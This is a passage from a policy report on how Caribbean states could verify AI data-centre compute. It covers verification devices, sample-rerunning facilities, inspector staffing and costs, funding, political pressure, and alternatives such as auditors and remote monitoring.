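Harack and colleagues propose a stronger scheme in which companies would install special-purpose verification devices in their data centres, and governments would create a separate data centre that they had all checked and could trust.

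Cankaya and colleagues have designed one such device. It relies on hashes, short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash. The device would work as follows:

1. All traffic between the accelerators and the outside world passes through the device.
2. The device removes places where an operator could hide a message, such as unused parts of a data packet or tiny differences in timing. Where it needs random numbers, both sides contribute, so neither controls the result.
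3. It calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the inspectors. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator can see that nothing else is leaking out.
4. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator has to send the original data to a trusted facility, which checks that they match the hashes and can then rerun the computation.

By the same sampling formula, if 0.1 per cent of records were misreported, checking 3,200 would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, however much traffic had passed through.

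The design is meant to stop the results of a secret job from leaving the site, but it doesn't directly prevent the job. Accelerators don't always give exactly the same answer twice, so an operator could hide information in the small differences. By Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case estimate, a site with 200,000 accelerators could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days, and one with 75,000 could do it in about six. Recent software that makes the answers repeatable could prevent most of this leakage.

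The device is also still a design. The group's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built parts of such a system that run at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Checks could also be built into the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that adding reliable meters to accelerators would take 18 months to four years, and that enough of the world's accelerators would have them after another four years. Most accelerators at a site that opened in 2028 would probably lack these meters.

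### A trusted facility that reruns samples

Once inspectors have a record that the operator can't alter, they need a facility where they can test it. To check training, the facility would rerun a random stretch of the declared run, starting from the model as it stood at the beginning of that stretch and using the same data and code. The result should closely match the version that the operator saved at the end of the stretch. To check inference, the facility would put a sample of the recorded questions to the declared model and compare its answers with the recorded ones. A mismatch would suggest that the operator had run something else.

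In the arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, neither side has to trust the other completely. The inspectors supply and run the computers, while the operator's side controls the outer room, searches people as they leave, and blocks radio signals. Much information can go in, but only a little can come out, ideally just a pass or a fail.

An operator could invent a convincing record of training that never took place, so the facility would need further tests to detect fake records. It might also need the same type of accelerator as the data centre, and inspectors would have to consider whether the manufacturer had tampered with that hardware.

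Secure enclaves might do some of this work without a separate building. An enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs an agreed program and hides the data even from the machine's owner. The company supplies its model, the inspectors supply their tests, and both see only the result. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), each participant can check, without relying on a central service, that the right program ran. This would suit a small state that did not want to depend on Washington's assurances, provided it had somebody who could read the program.

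Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Intel reported that 55 security flaws were found in 2024 in its own protections of this type and those of its rival AMD. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that today's versions would keep out every state.

### Could a region share the facility?

A small facility would be enough for one site if the team checked only a small fraction of the work. To repeat 0.1 per cent of the work of 75,000 accelerators, it would need about 75 of the same type running continuously. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100, so 75 would cost $2.25 million, before the building, guards and staff. In a week, the 75 accelerators could repeat ten minutes of the whole site's training, which could be split into 300 two-second samples. Checking inference would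 take much less computing, since each record is only one question and its answer.

The facility would resemble a chemical laboratory in some respects. Its staff would not need the power to enter anyone's property, and governments could test it as the OPCW tests laboratories before designating them. They could send it a mixture of true and false records and fail it if it accused an honest operator.

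Secrecy makes the AI case much harder. A soil sample has no commercial value, but the record of a training run can include an unreleased model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An American company would be reluctant to send that to a facility in Barbados overseen by four governments. Placing the facility beside the data centre would shorten the journey, but Trinidad and Tobago would then control the police and electricity supply. Accelerators also become outdated within a few years, so the region would have to keep buying new ones to match the operator's.

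The region could own the building, help guard it and train some of its staff. It could not vet the chips and software alone, and it would have to persuade the operator that somebody competent had vetted them. A worldwide facility therefore seems more realistic. It would be shared as the OPCW's laboratories are, with regional branches if demand justified them.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about what it would take to build verification into AI hardware, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to complete impossibility.

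### Sorting the steps

For each step, the table lists what a regional team could do with ordinary staff and equipment, what it could do if others supplied the tools, and what it could not do in 2026.

| Step | Now | With outside tools | Beyond the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sites | Search images, customs data and electricity records | Use allies' intelligence | Rule out small or well-hidden sites |
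| Declaration | Collect lists and compare them with imports | Match them with manufacturers' sales records | Follow every accelerator from the factory |
| Counting | Check a random sample of serial numbers | Test the secret numbers inside the chips | Guarantee that nobody has copied those numbers |
| Network | Trace cables and seal unused ports | Record traffic continuously | Catch training designed to use little bandwidth |
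| Usage records | Compare bills with electricity use | Fit tamper-evident meters to racks | Account for every accelerator-hour |
| Workload | Question staff and customers | Sort training from inference by power use | Prove that the declared workload is the real one |

The first column lists checks that customs officers, accountants, electricians and network engineers could do after a short course. The checks in the middle column depend on foreign suppliers, and inspectors would have to confirm for themselves that a meter or classifier worked, since the country that supplied it might have an interest in the result. The checks in the last column need further research before even the United States and China could do them.

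A team could practise the checks in the first column before any AI site opened. The secure data centre that Trinidad's government is building will have racks, cables, serial numbers and an electricity bill, as telecoms companies' sites across the Caribbean already do. A few trial inspections would show how long it takes to open a server and check one serial number. If it took 30 minutes instead of ten, the three pairs would need more than six days instead of two to search for a 1 per cent error.

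## Staffing and paying a regional AI team, and the alternatives to it

A regional team needs staff before it can try even a practice inspection, and the companies it would inspect pay some specialists several times what governments do. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 article for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior machine learning engineers who work on the most advanced models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fairly few private employers compete for nuclear and chemical inspectors, whereas AI companies would want to hire most people who could inspect an AI data centre.

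The article cites no source for either range, but the lower one looks right. OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2)*, a vacancy notice that closed in May 2026, offered the head of the verification division about $15,952 a month, or $191,000 a year. Ordinary inspectors must earn less. International officials usually pay no national income tax, which narrows the gap a little.

The higher range matters less than it seems, because the largest salaries go to people who design new models, and Caribbean employers already hire staff for the simpler checks at ordinary rates. The team would compete with AI companies mainly for people who can tell from power readings and logs what a site is computing. It would need about three of them, since one or two would leave it vulnerable to a single resignation. Hiring even three would be awkward, because each would probably earn several times as much as the ministers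 they report to.

### Finding and keeping specialists

One option is secondment, in which another employer lends the team a specialist for a year or two. The specialist keeps a career to return to, and the team may only have to reimburse the employer for an ordinary salary. But most people with the rarest skills work at AI companies and chip makers, and they would have a conflict of interest. Borrowing from government institutes and universities is safer, though they have fewer such people.

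University posts would suit the Caribbean better than most regions, because the University of the West Indies already has campuses in several countries. In 2026 it signed a partnership with the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU), an intergovernmental body for telecommunications policy. The university says one of the partnership's first tasks is to set up an institute for intelligent systems and their governance. At the 20 days per inspection assumed earlier, inspecting two sites twice a year would take 80 days of each specialist's time, so two lecturers could split the work and still teach. Research time and a secure job might partly make up for the lower pay.

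However, inspectors have to keep secrets, which conflicts with academics' wish to publish. Universities also need money from industry. The University of the West Indies' *Strengthening AI Innovation in Trinidad and Tobago* announces a partnership with the American Chamber of Commerce of Trinidad and Tobago that includes joint research projects. Nothing suggests the partnership is improper, but both companies behind Trinidad's proposed sites are American, and a lecturer whose department hoped for a grant from one of them would be a poor choice of inspector.

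The OPCW normally limits professional staff to seven years, which spreads the posts among more countries and should stop inspectors from growing too comfortable with the plants they visit. But the organisation loses a lot of experience this way. According to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), 35 inspectors reached the end of their terms in 2023, and 21 of them led inspection teams. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 100 inspectors, so roughly a third left in one year. Many of the junior inspectors who remained had missed out on experience during the pandemic.

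Member states therefore let the OPCW rehire former inspectors for up to three years, in no more than a fifth of inspector posts. They adopted this as an exceptional and interim measure, but have allowed it since 2014 and renewed it four times. In March 2025 the Executive Council relaxed the rule further, allowing up to 20 former staff at a time to return for a second seven-year term, normally after three years away (OPCW, 2025).

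A team of nine could not cope with a year like 2023. If all nine started when the first site opened in 2028, they would all leave in 2035, so their starting dates would have to be staggered. They would also need regular retraining. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so an inspector would see at least three changes in seven years.

Fixed terms are a particular problem in AI because an inspector whose term is ending needs another job, and the operator is an obvious employer. The team could forbid its members to work for an inspected company for a year after leaving, and pay them in the meantime. With nine people on seven-year terms, about 1.3 would leave each year. At $130,000 each, the ban would cost about $167,000 a year. It would put off some applicants, but without it an operator could legally reward a friendly inspector with a job.

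The team could also leave the hardest analysis to others, such as a worldwide facility that reruns samples of the declared work. The budget is a strong reason to do this, because the team would then need only enough expertise to collect the evidence properly and judge whether the results made sense.

### What nine people would cost

No such regional team exists, so this estimate assumes that each of its nine members would cost between $200,000 and $600,000 a year, including travel, insurance and a share of the office. The lower figure would cover a salary of $130,000 and $70,000 of other costs. The higher figure might cover a salary of $450,000, which is still below the range for senior engineers.

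At $200,000 to $600,000 per person, a team of nine would cost $1.8 million to $5.4 million a year. The two proposed Trinidadian sites total 450 MW (bne IntelliNews, *Trinidad bets on AI infrastructure despite mounting resource concerns*, 2026), so the team would cost $4,000 to $12,000 per megawatt a year.

A one-megawatt load running all year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours (1,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours), which costs $438,000 at an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The inspectors would add roughly 1 to 3 per cent to the power bill.

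The result depends heavily on which sites companies build. Trinidad's neighbour Guyana has signed a memorandum with the American chip maker Cerebras Systems for a site of up to 100 MW, about 45 per cent of the country's peak electricity demand, according to Guyana Standard. The same nine people could cover that site.

| Sites built | Megawatts | Cost per megawatt | Share of power bill |
|---|---|---|---|
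| Hummingbird's in Trinidad only | 150 | $12,000–36,000 | 2.7–8.2% |
| Both in Trinidad | 450 | $4,000–12,000 | 0.9–2.7% |
| Both in Trinidad and the one in Guyana | 550 | $3,300–9,800 | 0.7–2.2% |
| Both in Trinidad, with Hummingbird's grown to 500 MW | 800 | $2,250–6,750 | 0.5–1.5% |

Guyana's site would lower the average and give Trinidad something to inspect in return for opening its own sites. It would also complicate the work, because Cerebras makes very large chips quite unlike Nvidia's, and the team's hardware specialists would have to know both.

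A sensible team would pay its workload specialists more than its other staff. Three specialists at $600,000 each and six other people at $200,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or about 1.5 per cent of the power bill for 450 MW.

The budget leaves out the computers for rerunning samples. Covering 450 MW would take three times as many accelerators as covering 150 MW, and they would cost $6.75 million. Replacing them every four years would add $1.7 million a year, nearly doubling the cheaper budget, and the team would still have to pay for a building and guards.

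Operators could easily afford any of these sums. At $30,000 each, the roughly 225,000 accelerators at the two sites would cost about $6.75 billion, more than a thousand times as much as the most expensive team. The operators would worry instead about interruptions and the risk to their secrets.

The team would still cost more per inspection than an established inspectorate. The OPCW (2025) budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and provides for 210 industry inspections. Even if those inspections used the whole verification budget, each would cost only €158,000. A regional team that inspected each of two sites twice a year would spend $450,000 to $1.35 million per inspection. An AI inspection would involve far more work than a day at a chemical plant, but much of the difference comes from spreading nine salaries over four visits.

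### Dues, fees and donations

If four governments shared the budget equally, each would pay $450,000 to $1.35 million a year. Grenada would pay as much as Trinidad and Tobago, which has more than ten times as many people and would have the data centres. If Trinidad and Tobago paid the largest share instead, it could threaten to withhold the money when it disliked a report.

Governments withhold or delay their dues even when nobody has accused them of anything. In November 2025, 32 of the OPCW's 193 members, about one in six, were in arrears. The organisation keeps a reserve of €8 to €9 million for such gaps, roughly a tenth of its yearly budget. A reserve of that proportion would be too small for a regional team with four members paying equal shares, which would lose a quarter of its income if one stopped paying.

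A fee on operators is fairer, because the companies create the need for inspection. It would resemble the rule that makes states repay the OPCW for inspecting chemical weapons and the plants that made them, though these repayments come to only about €248,000 in 2026 and some states are behind with them too. However, the team's jobs would depend on the site staying open. If fees were set by megawatts, the larger Trinidadian site would provide two-thirds of the income, and inspectors who reported a serious breach there might lose their jobs as a result. A fee for each inspection would be worse, because the operator could save money by objecting to visits and the team would have a reason to make unnecessary ones.

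Donors paid for most of the Caribbean's work on Resolution 1540, and the coordinator's post seems to have lapsed after O'Neil Hamilton left. The OPCW also relies on donors for its most sensitive work. In 2025 its members decided that the mission in Syria should be funded mainly by voluntary contributions, with a small transfer from the regular budget. A donor can end such a mission by moving its money elsewhere. The most likely donor to a Caribbean team, the United States, is also home to the companies the team would inspect.

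Some funding arrangements do less damage than others, though none is harmless. Host governments could make each operator's licence conditional on a fixed yearly fee per megawatt, owed whether or not inspections took place, and pay the fees into a fund that all members controlled. If operators paid two years in advance, the team would have time after a closure to finish its report and find other work. Member dues could pay the head of the team, whose judgement matters most. Donors could buy equipment and courses, which would remain useful after a grant ended.

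### Pressure from companies and their governments

Trinidad's government could lose a lot by annoying an investor. TTT's *Government Signs Three MOUs For Potential US$5 Billion Investment* describes a package that includes reopening a steel plant. The US$5 billion is close to a fifth of the country's yearly output. The investment may not happen, but a minister who has announced it will not want inspectors to scare investors away.

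A company has the most influence before it builds a data centre, when it can still go to another country. Unfortunately, this is also when the government has to ask for inspection rights. After building, the company could ship out the accelerators, but it cannot move the building or the power supply. Regulation does sometimes delay projects. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, found reports of serious setbacks in 12 per cent of data centre projects outside the United States. The most common causes were political or regulatory trouble in the host country and shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips.

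They mainly study who runs these data centres. They collected public information on 775 projects in 123 countries and recorded each operator's nationality. US companies ran 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value, because their projects were larger. Among projects meant for AI, the US share by value was 56 per cent. Companies from the host country ran only 11 per cent of the total by value.

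The 48 per cent is a rough estimate. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value. Among the projects with a known operator, the American share was about 75 per cent. They counted planned projects as well as finished ones, used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, nearly two years before Trinidad signed its memorandums.

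A company's home government can often give it orders wherever it works. American and Chinese laws oblige their companies to hand over data even when they store it abroad. Richardson and colleagues calculate that this might extend American influence to about 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. About 54 per cent is in the United States, and if American companies run 48 per cent of the other 46 per cent, the total is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76.

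The American government's influence could help or hurt a small host state. A US agency could order an operator in Trinidad to keep honest records, with penalties that no Caribbean government could match, but it could also forbid the operator to show those records to foreigners. The operator would then face conflicting orders, and the inspectors would probably lose, because the outcome depends on enforcement and on the company's cooperation. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States to have to negotiate such claims with host countries. Trinidad would do best to settle the question in writing with both the operator and the US government before construction starts.

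Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and could gain leverage over the United States because moving a data centre is so expensive. A regional treaty that admitted inspectors from several countries would add to the first worry. Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's charitable arm, asks which computing jobs should go where and on what conditions, and doesn't conclude that foreign sites are unacceptable. It plans to publish a framework by about May 2027. If Caribbean governments proposed their inspection terms before then, Washington might treat inspection as one of the conditions instead of as an intrusion.

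Security worries have a real basis. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. An inspection team's files, with floor plans and the position of every rack, would be useful to an attacker, so the team would have to protect them as carefully as the operator does.

### Who inspects under past treaties

It is still unclear whether a regional team is the right body for verification. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied who verified compliance with 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database of 99 verification mechanisms. They distinguish between states that inspect each other, organisations created by the treaty, and existing organisations that take on the job.

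Treaties between two states use the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and an institution's inspectors only 5 per cent of the time. ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency shared by Argentina and Brazil, is an exception of this kind. Treaties with more members use an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a worldwide AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, modelled mainly on the OPCW, because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Coordination is hardly a problem for a regional agreement, since four states form only six pairs, whereas the OPCW's 193 members form 18,528. Neutrality matters a great deal, however, because Caribbean neighbours compete for the same investors. The database shows what governments chose in the past, which may not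 be what worked best.

An international inspectorate would also be by far the cheapest choice for the smallest states. The OPCW bases its dues on the UN scale, under which the smallest members pay 0.001 per cent, or about €800 of the €80 million due in 2026. Membership of an AI inspectorate with the same budget and scale would cost Grenada less than one inspector's travel to a single site.

No such inspectorate exists, and its prospects are mixed. In September 2026 Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in calling for binding international oversight of the most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*. The following month Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, told a conference in Singapore that countries could not turn cybersecurity over to international institutions. His remark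 concerned cybersecurity rather than AI treaties, but his government would have to agree to any inspectorate that covered American companies.

An international body's inspection powers can also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any site. The OPCW reported in 2025 that no member had requested one since the convention came into force in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states are unwilling to accuse a country that has a powerful protector, and they would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. A Caribbean agreement could copy this cheaply. If a site's electricity use differed from the declared figure by more than, say, 10 per cent, the team would visit without Barbados, for example, having to accuse Trinidad.

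### Auditors, AI institutes and remote monitoring

Governments could also hire private auditors, borrow experts from a larger country's AI institute, or rely mainly on instruments. The table gives rough costs for two sites inspected twice a year.

| Option | Yearly cost to the region | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional team | $1.8–5.4 million | Knows the sites and can come quickly | Hard to staff |
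| International inspectorate | Very little for the smallest members | Specialists and neutrality | Does not exist |
| Hired auditors | About $1.4 million | No idle staff | Conflicts of interest |
| Larger state's institute | Mostly the lender's | Rare expertise | The lender's own interests |
| Remote monitoring | Unknown, as some devices are still designs | Watches all year | Cannot look behind a door |

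The figure for auditors assumes $3,000 per person per day. Four inspections, each taking six people 20 days, require 480 days of work and cost $1.44 million. Auditors cost less than the $1.8 million team unless the region needs five or more inspections a year. They would always cost less than the $5.4 million team, because its nine people work only 1,620 days a year in total, and auditors would charge $4.9 million for that many days. But their price would rise if they had to hire the same rare specialists as the team.

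Much of the work is ordinary auditing, such as checking serial numbers against invoices, but the firms that could do it may have other business with the operators. Ernst & Young, one of the world's largest audit firms, could not audit the 300 MW site because it is the government's partner there, and its main rivals may already audit the accounts of the companies involved. There is also no agreed standard to audit against. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called in October for minimum standards for AI testing, like those in accounting, and for certified independent auditors. Until these exist, each government would have to write its own instructions, and an auditor who wanted the contract again might interpret them leniently.

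An institute in a larger or richer country would have fewer commercial ties. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, tests models for data leaks, fraud, harmful content and cybersecurity threats, and Gill recommended it as an example for others. Testing models takes different skills from inspecting a data centre, but the institute could still check whether a workload classifier is reliable before the regional team uses it, or train the team's three workload specialists.

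The choice of helper would be political. An American institute would be checking American companies, so neighbouring states might doubt its findings. A Chinese one would probably alarm both the operators and the US government. In South-East Asia, governments are already weighing such offers. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026) reports that Vietnam's deputy science minister proposed joint research with China on AI testing and safety assessment that September. For the Caribbean, Singapore has the advantage of being a small state with no obvious stake in Trinidad's sites.

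Remote monitoring suits inspection by institutions, which use it eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's data. Examples include the IAEA's cameras and seals and the 337 monitoring stations and laboratories planned to detect nuclear tests. Watching a site without such tools takes many people. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside one Soviet factory for thirteen years to check the lorries that left it.

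For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on remote monitoring, with inspectors as a backup. The monitoring would use power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in cloud use, and readings that companies volunteer. Caribbean governments can already get power and chip import records, but companies control the cloud data and the readings, which small states would find hard to obtain without foreign help.

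Instruments would reduce the number of visits but could not end them, because somebody has to check that each meter is connected to the right cable. Past treaties also provide precedents for a rule against hiding things from satellites and similar tools. All 17 clauses that researchers found on this subject, ten against interference and seven against concealment, were in treaties between two states, but nothing prevents a regional agreement from including such a clause.

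### Regional AI bodies in 2026

South-East Asia has gone furthest towards a shared AI body. On 26 October 2025, leaders of the 11-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations declared the creation of an AI safety network at their summit in Kuala Lumpur (ASEAN, 2025). The region's digital ministers endorsed the network in January 2026, and its secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026).

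The ASEAN AI Safety Network might not carry out inspections. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes it as a voluntary, non-binding body that will share knowledge, coordinate research and support safeguards. ASEAN's leaders left ministers to decide how to fund it. MyDIGITAL, a Malaysian government company, expects partnerships with industry leaders in *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, so it will also matter who pays for those partnerships.

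Malaysia is also setting up a national AI safety institute to test models and try to break their safeguards, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO* on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. If the institute gains skilled staff, the regional network could borrow them, but the network would then rely heavily on a government that is trying to attract data centres.

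In an April comparison of regional blocs, the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (2026) classed the African Union's continental AI strategy as a strategic framework. A strategy does not give inspectors the right to enter a building. The comparison also found that CARICOM was the only one among similar blocs with no collective AI instrument of any kind.

The Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU) and the University of the West Indies held the Caribbean's first AI forum in Trinidad on 23 and 24 July, where they launched the final report of the Caribbean AI Task Force (University of the West Indies, *Inaugural Caribbean AI Forum unveils Caribbean AI Task Force Final Report*, 2026). According to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, the task force had 36 members and made seven recommendations, on subjects including governance, digital infrastructure, skills and climate resilience. The report also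 has a chapter on regional leadership and trade (CTU, *CAITF Final Report*, 2026). The task force could only advise, so any power to inspect would still need a treaty and national laws.

CARICOM's security agency, IMPACS, may be the most useful existing body for a regional inspectorate, although it does not specialise in AI. It opened a Cyber Fusion Unit in February 2024 to gather intelligence on attacks against the region's computer networks. According to IMPACS's *CARICOM Cyber Security and Cybercrime Action Plan* (2025), the region has trained 334 police, prosecutors and judges in cybercrime and cybersecurity, and several states have laboratories for examining computers. The plan proposes a regional pool of cyber specialists with standard job descriptions and certificates. An AI team could recruit its network engineers from that pool and use the same certificates.

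IMPACS admits that training so far has been "fragmented and donor-dependent", and the European Union helped to prepare the new plan. Placing inspectors in the Cyber Fusion Unit would also create a conflict, because the unit is supposed to help companies, including operators, after an attack. Operators might stop reporting attacks if the people who came to help could return as inspectors. The inspectors and the unit could share recruits and training without that problem if the inspectors had their own office and files.
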